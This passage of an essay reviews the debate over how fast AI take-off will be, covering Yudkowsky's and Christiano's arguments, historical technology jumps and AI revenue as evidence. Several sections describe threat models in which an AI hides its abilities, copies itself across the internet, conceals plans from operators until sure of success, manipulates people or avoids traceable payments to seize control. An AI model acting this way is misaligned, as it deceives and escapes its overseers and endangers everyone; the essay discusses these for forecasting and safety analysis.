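A detailed answer took more than three years. Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, then debated it with Christiano in a text chat on 14 September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, without growth ever reaching 3,000%, and then an AI to kill everyone within seconds.

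Yudkowsky accepted that a worse version nearly always comes first, but he thought this proved very little. The physicists who built the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, in Chicago, had an almost self-sustaining one an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. A worse version might come an hour earlier or ten years earlier, and the world has time to change only if the gap is long. Christiano's test for a slow take-off requires a gap of at least four years, and the fact that worse versions are easier to build does not imply a gap that long.

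Yudkowsky mainly disputed the claim that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much effect as a slightly better one. He argued that an early system can contain 95% of the ideas in a later one and have less than 10% of its impact. He asked which company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions.

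Christiano answered that his claim was about what the earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology they would contain. He argued that if one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, there would have been a system years earlier that could do it in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to take off.

That deals with Amazon and Bitcoin, but Christiano now has to show that developers will pass through every level of performance, including those just below the most dangerous one, and spend a reasonable time at each. His reason for expecting this is mostly commercial. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could almost certainly have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous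 profits.

Yudkowsky thought this argument assumed that owners could safely run their systems at full power. In his view, any AI able to transform the world quickly, despite resistance from governments and companies, would also be able to escape control. Sensible developers would hold such a system back, so its profits would never appear. The commercial argument is therefore stronger for systems that are clearly too weak to be dangerous than for the last ones built before an AI escapes control.

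### Humans and chimpanzees

The day before Christiano's essay appeared, Grace and her colleagues published AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which reviews eleven arguments for a jump. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that the debate had disappointed her because it had changed few minds and much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She and her colleagues replied to each of the eleven arguments and listed what would make them take it more seriously. None convinced them, but they called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

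Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden jump. The two species have similar brains and split from a common ancestor only a few million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. If a small change to a brain had such a large effect, a small change to an AI system might too.

He replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction over the next few generations, not for the abilities that make humans powerful. Humans are not so far ahead of other apes at surviving and reproducing, and their ability to do science was close to an accidental by-product. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can change suddenly when it happens to improve along with something else. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should discover useful abilities early and improve them steadily. Scott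 Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but whose managers forgot to set up a sales department. When they finally do, sales go from almost nothing to millions, but only because they had neglected something obvious.

AI Impacts gave the same reply and added that humans may owe much of their success to language and sharing inventions, in which case the large difference is between groups rather than individual brains. The reviewers also considered a version of the argument based on brain size, in which more hardware would make AI disproportionately better. They replied that developers would already be using cheap hardware before AI approached human level, an objection that also applies to Bostrom's hardware overhang.

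Yudkowsky thought the reply about selection missed the important point. Natural selection adds a modest number of genes, each of which has to help its owner in the short run. If a few such changes took an animal from chipping stone axes to building nuclear reactors, then designs exist in which a small addition produces a very wide range of abilities, whether or not anything was selecting for reactors. Developers looking for usefulness might find such a design sooner than evolution did, but he saw no reason why they would first find one that was 95% as general and spend years selling it.

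In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's reply and moved slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off. A commenter on the post argued that the dispute depends on whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep making every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. If no such changes exist for chimpanzees, humans crossed a real threshold, and AI will presumably have to cross one too. If they do exist, evolution did not produce them, and Christiano's case depends on developers being more thorough than evolution was.

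Although developers are more deliberate than evolution, they can only look for improvements they have some idea how to find, and they measure usefulness with particular tests and products. They wouldn't be selecting for an ability that didn't help with any of those, just as evolution wasn't selecting early apes for their ability to do science.

A reader of "Takeoff speeds" raised a version of the argument that was harder to answer, based on differences between people. The mathematician John von Neumann had a roughly average-sized brain but was far better than most people at creating technology. Christiano thought his reply still applied, though less strongly, because evolution comes closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. He compared human variation in intelligence with variation in running speed, then looked up how long the land speed record had taken to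 rise by similar amounts. The record had risen much faster than he expected, and he admitted that the comparison seemed to count against him.

### Nuclear weapons and missing insights

Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around half the power of TNT by weight to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several features that might explain the jump. The weapons released a kind of energy that people had only just learned to use. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of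 material, below which there is no explosion.

Even for nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depends on what one measures. AI Impacts noted that they were not obviously a sudden improvement in destruction per dollar, because they were so expensive. But their expense did not stop the United States from using them against Japan in 1945, and an AI project that spent heavily to gain an enormous advantage could likewise use it.

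In another of the 2021 discussions, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that the history of steam engines and telescopes would have been a poor guide to the first atomic bomb, and that people should have relied on the physics. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that entirely new physics was a good reason to expect a jump, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. He supposed that Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was different in kind from what neural networks were already doing, which would be the equivalent of new physics, but he was not persuaded.

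The missing-insight argument, which Byrnes bases on the size of the human genome, is that intelligence may be simple enough to discover in one or a few large steps. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. To be persuaded, it wanted a strong reason to think intelligence was unusually simple for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

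Christiano asked for historical examples of a single insight transforming a valuable technology. One reader suggested that a jump could come from a better algorithm for some crucial step, one that makes a hopelessly slow calculation practical. Christiano said a single case with real economic impact would make him more sympathetic. The reader had seen this happen only once, in unpublished work with no commercial use yet, and supposed that researchers had already found the giant improvements on problems many people cared about.

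Yudkowsky offered a list that included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, the transformer and two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and its accuracy astonished people in the field who had already been surprised by the first AlphaFold. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had combined many known techniques in a way that nobody else knew at the time.

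Christiano did not regard AlphaGo as a counterexample to gradual progress. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, an earlier Go program, and then DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Christiano expected playing strength to rise fairly smoothly with research spending, and he thought the jump equalled only a few years of earlier progress. In his view, an individual AI project might improve suddenly when its staff learned a trick they had been missing, but the best system in the world would rarely do so, because the leading projects would already know the easy tricks.

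If this explanation is right, jumps should be less likely in a field that already has large budgets, and fairly common where a rich organisation turns to a problem that others have neglected. Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about what had happened in Go and still disagree about AGI, if they had different views on whether the decisive research would be crowded or neglected.

### Recursive self-improvement

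The other arguments concern how AI reaches human level, whereas recursive self-improvement mostly concerns what happens afterwards. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, criticised other writers for conflating the two, which he calls the "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath" hypotheses. Either could be true without the other, so AGI could, for example, emerge gradually and then improve itself explosively. Garfinkel considered sudden emergence the less likely of the two. If he is right, people will probably see AGI coming, even if they have little time to react once it arrives.

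Christiano applied the same rule to the self-improvement argument, replying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Much like Hanson, AI Impacts argued that feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate everything else. It also granted that a loop could be smooth at every step and still feel like a jump to the people living through it.

Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom causes some average number of further splits, called the multiplication factor. After 10,000 rounds, less than 0.005% of the reaction remains if the factor is 0.999, but it has grown about 22,000-fold if the factor is 1.001. By the same reasoning, an AI slightly worse at self-improvement than another might show almost none of the other's effects.

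The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't give a speed in days or months. A round in a nuclear pile takes a fraction of a second, while AI researchers often need months to design, train and test a new system. Christiano's main reply was that the starting points also differ. A pile below the threshold is doing nothing, but human researchers are already improving AI at a good rate. AI assistance adds to their work and becomes the larger part when it is about as productive as they are. At that point, he thought, AI's impact would take something like a year to double, rather than a few weeks. He compared this to human culture, which overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

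He did not expect the process to stay slow. He suggested that the overall speed of AI research might double, double again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Physical limits would end the process before then, but "gradual" here describes the shape of the curve, so a gradual take-off could still leave little time to react.

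Christiano also thought a sudden take-off very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, and then one day changed their minds. Yudkowsky described a less deliberate route. A laboratory might use a system to help build smaller ones, then apply the system's successor to itself, see good results, and give it ten times the computing time. The system could become more general than anyone intended, realise that it should hide its abilities, and build a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. He offered this only as an illustration, and complained that readers tended to treat such stories as his whole case.

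### Thresholds of usefulness

Steady technical progress can have a sudden effect if a technology isn't useful below a certain level of performance. Extending a boat's range doesn't help it reach the next island until it can go the whole distance. AI systems might likewise improve steadily for years until one of them could do something that transforms the world.

AI Impacts answered with an imaginary market in which guns shoot at 100 metres a second but would be a hundred times more valuable at 500. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to reach 500, and customers would pay accordingly. The speed of guns would jump, but value for money wouldn't, because the extra cost would use up most of the gain. The reviewers called the argument theoretical and did not know how well history supported it. It also works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and can raise the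 money to reach it early.

Human ability might be such a threshold. A system slightly worse than a person is of little use to an employer who can hire the person, while one that is slightly better could replace millions of people. The reviewers replied that workers differ in skill and jobs consist of many tasks, so machines would overtake different people at different tasks at different times. People can also combine their strengths with a machine's. For example, drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could drive.

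A related argument is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could quickly become millions. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused. A company that writes a better audio player can copy it onto millions of machines, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying makes an existing jump larger but cannot create one if the previous software was nearly as good.

Yudkowsky's thresholds are harder to answer with Christiano's commercial argument, because they come from the AI's situation rather than from the market. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have good reason to behave well, since they would probably notice the rest. If it became sure of hiding everything, it could act. A rise of a few percentage points in its ability to hide its plans would then change its behaviour completely. Nobody would invest in reaching that threshold,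 so investment would not make the change gradual. However, the AI would still have to be powerful enough to win once it acted, and other people's AI systems, if they were nearly as capable, could help to stop it.

### Jumps in the history of technology

By early 2015, AI Impacts was collecting examples of sudden advances in technology to learn how likely one was in AI (AI Impacts, 2015). By April 2020, Grace and her colleagues had examined 37 trends. For each, they chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest structure, extended its past growth as a straight line or an exponential curve, and looked for advances far above that projection. They measured each jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to reach the same level.

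In early 1858, for example, the fastest way to send a short message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month that year. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* estimates that it was worth 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, so anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

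Grace and her colleagues called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable reading of the earlier trend. Ten events caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | About 13 m to 62.5 m |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
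| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | More than a week to less than a day |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Restored the link after eight years without one |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Far beyond earlier bridges |
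| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to TNT | About 2 to about 4,500 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | Time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York | About 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | About 30 K to over 90 K |

Five more events caused moderate, robust jumps, and another 48 caused departures from trends that were too irregular for Grace to be sure. One event can affect several measures, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* attributes 88 jumps of at least ten years to these 63 events. The jumps occurred in 20 of the 38 trends it counts.

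More than half of the trends contained a jump, but the researchers had gone looking for jumps. According to a commenter replying to Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, people suggested technologies that might have advanced suddenly, and the researchers gathered full data only on those that still looked promising after a quick check. Sempere instead looked for jumps in 50 technologies and found 12 that looked big. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The commenter thought this estimate reasonable but possibly too high.

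The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that curve cuts the lead to 11 or 13 years. AI researchers also have to choose a curve when they judge whether a new system is above the trend.

Many of the jumps were less important than they look. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired a small shell so inaccurately that it could hit only a target the size of a city, and its German builders wanted mainly to frighten Parisians. Both were extreme on one measure because their makers sacrificed others that mattered more. This supports Christiano's expectation that measures of overall value change more smoothly than technical ones.

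The flight and the missile are better evidence for thresholds. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft then improved quickly in speed and range. By the time one could cross nonstop, aircraft were much faster than ships, so the transatlantic speed record jumped, reflecting sixteen years of progress at once. Missiles had an even sharper threshold, since an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. But Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. If AI crosses a threshold in the same way, there may be years of visible progress on some other measure beforehand.

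These results justify starting with a low probability of a very large jump in any given technology, and an even lower probability of one that occurs near human-level AI. They are weak evidence about smaller jumps, which could matter just as much, because Grace's team counted only advances equal to at least ten years of progress. Their data would leave out a project that gained three years on its rivals, which can be a large lead. Bostrom estimated that the leading country was four months or less ahead of the next for three of the six technologies he considered.

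One person who returned to Grace's results about two years later was surprised by how many sudden advances Grace had found. They had come to believe that such advances barely happened, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception.

### MIRI's explanation

MIRI was the best-known proponent of the fast view, and its researchers were slow to answer these arguments. In 2018 Yudkowsky said that the AI Impacts review had already raised the level of the debate, but that many of its steps needed spelling out. He did not see why it mattered that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, given how quickly our ancestors acquired it. In 2019 a MIRI staff member said that nobody had found time for a full reply, because other research came first and the institute's views had many parts. The lack of a full reply does not mean that MIRI agreed with Christiano.

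Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that people who used the word "discontinuity" had usually misunderstood him. He thought different teams would build AI systems in different ways, and some of those systems would improve extremely steeply from the moment they began to work. His view did not depend entirely on one system leaping ahead during its own training. His example was Google's search engine, which improved very quickly between not working and working a little. Similarly, DeepMind made AlphaZero by taking AlphaGo apart and rebuilding it to learn faster, rather than just training AlphaGo for longer. Soares thought a new AI system might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after its makers finished it.

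Grace answered that one system doing far better than the one before it was what she meant by a discontinuity. By her definition Soares did expect a jump, and he had explained where it would come from. The disagreement with Christiano was then about whether the best earlier systems would be close behind. One commenter, describing MIRI's side, thought the two camps were not far apart on whether the final stage would take months or years, but disagreed about whether something nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important ability would exist before AGI did.

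### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano differed in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their exchange trying to translate each other's terms, and some of their apparent disagreement disappeared. Yudkowsky agreed that AI would write code and solve scientific problems before it became dangerous, and Christiano agreed that the last stage could be very fast. Several real differences remained.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what general intelligence is like. Yudkowsky thought that systems such as GPT-3 had learned a huge number of shallow patterns, and that there was a deeper form of intelligence that would apply to almost everything once somebody built it. He thought the dangerous system might be the first to reach this core, or the first to pass the equivalent of a multiplication factor of one in a nuclear chain reaction. Christiano rejected all of these models and expected usefulness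 to rise fairly smoothly with research and computing power. He thought an early version would appear somewhat before it was a very big deal, and that people would then improve it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how efficiently AI investment exploits the available opportunities. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", which are important facts that people could discover but few have. Yudkowsky read Christiano's view as ruling out any such secret on the way to AGI. On that view, nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before somebody else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would already know which approaches were promising and would be funding them.

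Yudkowsky thought the world rarely worked so well. He pointed out that governments had not built enough vaccine factories even during a pandemic. The Wright brothers had succeeded while the rest of the world spent far more on other ways to travel, and the first nuclear pile was a tiny part of military research. He thought trillions of dollars could go into AI and the dangerous prototype could still come from a neglected part of the field. He accepted that a well-funded industry might already be working directly towards AGI, as the chip industry works towards better chips, but he wanted Christiano to explain how he knew this was so.

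Christiano answered that large improvements are easy in a field that has received little investment, and much harder once an industry has spent trillions on it. In 2021 he estimated research spending on AI itself at about $10 billion a year, with another $100 billion on hardware, and he expected both to grow enormously. He admitted that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because competitors would have less time to find and use up the easy improvements.

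This is probably the most important of their differences, because many of the other arguments depend on it. Developers smooth out a threshold of usefulness only if they know it is there, and they find the simple changes that evolution missed only if they search in the right places. Rising investment since 2021 makes neglect less likely for language models and similar systems, but it has less effect on an approach like the one Byrnes describes, which most investors do not believe in.

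They also disagreed about how much weaker AI would be allowed to change. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would block most of its benefits. A company capable of building AI that ended the world might first build a true self-driving car, and still be waiting for approval of the car when the world ended. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build factories, robots and solar panels. He said the main thing he had learned from the conversation was that Yudkowsky did not expect a company to come out of nowhere with huge profits, even if one could come out of nowhere with a system that destroyed the world.

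That made the dispute hard to test. Christiano proposed measuring progress by how much less computing power a given task needed each year, or by the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky doubted that either measure had much to do with the danger. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit when events surprised other people but made few predictions in advance that differed from Christiano's. They looked for bets on near-term progress, with limited success.

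In a later round, Christiano described the disagreement as one about history. He expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else, and he understood Yudkowsky to be saying that it would be like nuclear weapons. He suspected that Yudkowsky would instead say that AI would be like other technologies, and that other technologies are full of sudden prototypes.

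Christiano still gave a fast take-off, by his own definition, about a 30% chance. He gave the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky had in mind a 10% to 20% chance.

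## Whether economically valuable AI would come first

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find bets that would settle their disagreement, but Christiano has proposed two tests of it, one based on the growth of world output and the other on the revenue of AI systems. Both follow from his view that weaker AI will transform the world before the most powerful AI exists.

### Two tests

In 2018, Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He expected the same order at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to get from AI that could raise growth to 50% a year to AI that could raise it to 100%.

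This test gives little early warning. Christiano thought that even in a slow take-off, AI would have a large effect on total output only when explosive growth was fairly close. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, he therefore suggested looking at revenue from AI.

He argued that if take-off is slow, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, and automating the whole economy will look like a continuation of the trend. If take-off is fast, these systems will earn less by that point, though he didn't know by how much. He suggested a range from $10 million a year, which he associated with ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of what he expected in a slow take-off.

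### Working the revenue test through

Christiano spread the probability of a fast take-off evenly over this range on a log scale, so that every tenfold increase in revenue gets an equal share. The range contains six tenfold increases. Once revenue has passed $1 billion without a take-off, two of the six are behind us. A believer in fast take-off would have given only a two-thirds chance of getting that far, while a believer in slow take-off would have been sure of it. The evidence therefore favours slow take-off by 1 divided by 2/3, or 3/2. For revenue of R dollars a year, the general formula is:

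factor in favour of slow take-off = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

The 13 is the exponent in 10¹³ dollars, or $10 trillion. Christiano later allowed for an upper limit of $100 trillion, which changes the 6 to a 7 and the 13 to a 14.

| AI revenue per year | Factor with a $10 trillion limit | Factor with a $100 trillion limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 |
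| $131 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |

The factor multiplies the odds of a slow take-off against a fast one. Someone who started with even odds and applied a factor of 3.2 would now give a fast take-off a 24% chance. Someone who started 90% confident of a fast take-off would still be 74% confident, so the revenue so far should make them less sure but still leave them expecting a fast take-off.

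Christiano conceded that evidence of this kind could never support the prediction of a fast take-off before one happened. He compared a person who thinks the world will end at a fixed time with one who thinks it could end at any moment before then. The second person's view becomes less likely each day the world doesn't end, even if it is correct. He thought this followed from what the two people believed, and he complained that people who expected a fast take-off, Yudkowsky in particular, would not accept the revenue growth as evidence against their view.

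### What the leading companies earn

In 2023 Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion that year and $10 billion a year in another two or three years, if not sooner. Revenue has grown at least that fast. Anthropic's rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI alone was therefore earning more than $10 billion a year by the middle of 2025.

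Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. It disclosed a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. A Wall Street Journal article, carried as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), cited unnamed people who put its run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The two run rates add up to $131 billion.

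In September, several news organisations had put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) attributes the higher figure to an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic on equal terms. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives another explanation, that investors started from $40 billion in August and added the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about.

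Run rates are also imprecise, because companies typically calculate them by assuming that one month's sales will continue for a year, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) explains. Actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion at OpenAI and, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, $16.96 billion at Anthropic. At that rate, the two companies together would bring in about $108 billion a year.

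These accounting differences hardly affect Christiano's test, because it uses a log scale. With the $10 trillion limit, the factor is just over 3 using third-quarter revenue, 3.2 using the latest run rates, and 3.3 counting OpenAI at $70 billion. Other companies' AI revenue would raise it a little further.

Christiano thought the cost of running AI might be a better measure than revenue, which depends on whether a transaction takes place between two companies or inside one. The choice currently makes little difference for Anthropic, which spent only slightly more than it earned in the third quarter. Its operating margin was minus 3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI still makes large operating losses, so counting its costs would give a higher total than counting its revenue.

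The factor depends more on the assumed range than on the accounting. Suppose everyone should have expected AI to earn at least $1 billion a year, whatever they thought about take-off. The range for a fast take-off then starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, and the factor falls from 3.2 to 2.1.

### Whether AI revenue could level off

Byrnes challenged the assumed range in the same 2023 discussion. He thought take-off would probably be fast, meaning less than two years between widespread knowledge of how AGI algorithms can work and the final explosion in AI capability. But he didn't regard LLMs as an early form of AGI, so he saw no reason to treat their revenue as evidence of how suddenly AGI would arrive.

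He gave an example from physics. The law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be absurd to claim that anyone who believes the law must assign equal probability to every tenfold range between a tiny fraction of a second and the lifetime of the universe. A physicist would use other knowledge to predict the half-life. Byrnes would likewise forecast LLM revenue from what the models can do and how large their markets are, and he objected that Christiano had attributed to him a forecast he had never made.

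Christiano answered that a claim about take-off speed is partly a claim about the world before take-off. If ordinary AI software transformed the economy first, take-off would be slow even if AGI later appeared overnight, and AGI might no longer be what safety researchers should focus on. He argued that Byrnes therefore had to believe the impact of such software would stop growing at some level, and asked what that level was. Unless Byrnes was certain that it lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year, he should have become at least slightly less confident as revenue passed each lower level. Christiano saw no principled reason why the software could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

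Byrnes suggested that LLMs might end up about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, but he thought people preparing for AGI would do mostly the same things with or without the internet. He put the internet's economic impact at more than $10 trillion. Christiano doubted that figure, but conceded that by his usual definition the question would stay open until AI reached about $100 trillion a year, which is why he offered the higher limit.

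Byrnes also thought that the first billion dollars of revenue was no evidence for either kind of take-off, because believers in both would have predicted it. Nobody reasonable, he argued, would have expected AI to earn less than $1 billion a year forever. The translation industry was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using bad but free online translation since the 1990s. Christiano replied that it had not been obvious to him that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write useful code. He did not know the limits of such systems, so he had to give weight to a wide range of outcomes.

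Byrnes and Christiano were closer to agreement on what LLMs had shown. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by LLMs' abilities, including himself, should change their views, but he didn't think the revenue figure was further evidence. Christiano had doubled his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world, from 25% to 50%. He reasoned that rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if these systems were going to be transformative, and had perhaps a 25% chance otherwise.

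Byrnes is right that the even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion was Christiano's own choice. For someone who always expected LLMs to become as important as the internet, revenue so far is no reason to doubt a fast take-off. It is much stronger evidence against the view that AI would remain commercially unimportant until a small group built the decisive system. The $131 billion is also more than twice Byrnes's figure for the whole translation industry, so it is harder to argue now than at $1 billion that everyone should have seen it coming. Byrnes also no longer says that LLMs will plateau, which makes it less clear what level of revenue would count against him.

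### Losing control before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo published a different objection at the end of 2020. He argued that economic growth is a poor guide to the danger from AI, for forecasting either when transformative AI will arrive or how fast take-off will be. In his view, the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That could happen when someone deploys a dangerous system, when the system finishes training, or years earlier if weaker systems have already changed the course of events for the worse.

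Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from more capable AI, but they may require different capabilities, and each would follow them after a delay. For world output to accelerate, companies have to turn AI into products and customers around the world have to adopt them. To take control, an AI would only have to neutralise its opponents. Kokotajlo thought the loss of control would probably come first, though he did not claim to know. He argued that anyone who expected the two to arrive together had to show that the capabilities were closely related and the delays similar.

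Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. But world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and output growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He took this to mean that people outside Europe had lost most of their chance to change the outcome before world growth accelerated. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison, since other people could probably find cases that suggested the opposite.

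The output test can therefore give the wrong answer about whether people had time to prepare. Suppose new AI products take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output, while a dangerous AI needs much less time to take control. Output would show no change beforehand, so take-off would be fast by Christiano's definition. Yet people might have spent years living with powerful AI and learning about its dangers. Kokotajlo would call that take-off slow. He preferred to judge take-off by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

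- whether smaller failures have given people warning
- how much AI systems differ from one another
- how widely people understand the risk
- whether several groups hold power
- how strange the world has become

He accepted that nobody could measure these as precisely as output, and thought it better to have a vague definition of the right thing.

Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he still expected economic output to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product. These products could speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better system existed. Anthropic's growth since 2023 is some evidence for this, since it shows that customers can adopt a new AI product within months.

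But learning to use a new technology well often takes longer than buying it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, summarising research on steam engines, electric dynamos and computers, write that such technologies require costly restructuring and can reduce output at first. If AI follows the same pattern, its effect on output could lag well behind the revenue from selling it.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay forecast growth and danger separately. They gave about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual economic growth above 20% within ten years, and the same chance that the risks of AI persuasion would become a serious public issue in that time. They put the chance of serious danger from power-seeking AI agents at about 20%.

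### Choosing what to count

Measuring world output also means choosing which goods to count and how much weight to give each. Suppose people spend $100 on a fixed basket of goods, half of it on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and $100 buys about 1.8 times as much as before. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys just under twice as much as before. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that these two cases look nearly the same in the output figures, although the second world would be far stranger.

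The result depends on how people respond to lower prices. In the example, they keep buying the same goods in the same proportions, so the expensive half limits how far output can rise. If they bought so much more of the cheap goods that they still spent half their money on them, a standard index of output would roughly triple in the example's first case and rise a hundredfold in its second. Under Christiano's definition, the same technical progress could therefore count as a slow or a fast take-off, depending on what people wanted to buy.

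Some of the most dangerous activity might not appear in output statistics. Another commenter observed that an AI could build machines, or manipulate people into helping it, without paying anyone. It might avoid payments deliberately, because investigators can trace them.

### Whether take-off has begun

In 2025 LessWrong users disagreed about whether Christiano's output test had started. One wrote that nobody had yet seen either of the doublings he described, and that they could not make out any effect of AI on world output. Take-off in that sense had not begun, so there had been little opportunity to learn whether it would be slow.

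Another user thought take-off had begun, but not in the form people had expected. They said people used the term to mean the period between AGI and superintelligence, and assumed that certain abilities would appear only in an AGI. Instead, systems that fall short of AGI are better than most humans in some areas and already make programmers and mathematicians more productive.

The reply was that Christiano had been writing about AI's effect on society, and that AI had clearly not yet transformed the world. Anyone who thinks take-off has already begun, or who expects superintelligence within a few years, is therefore describing something close to what Christiano would call a fast take-off.

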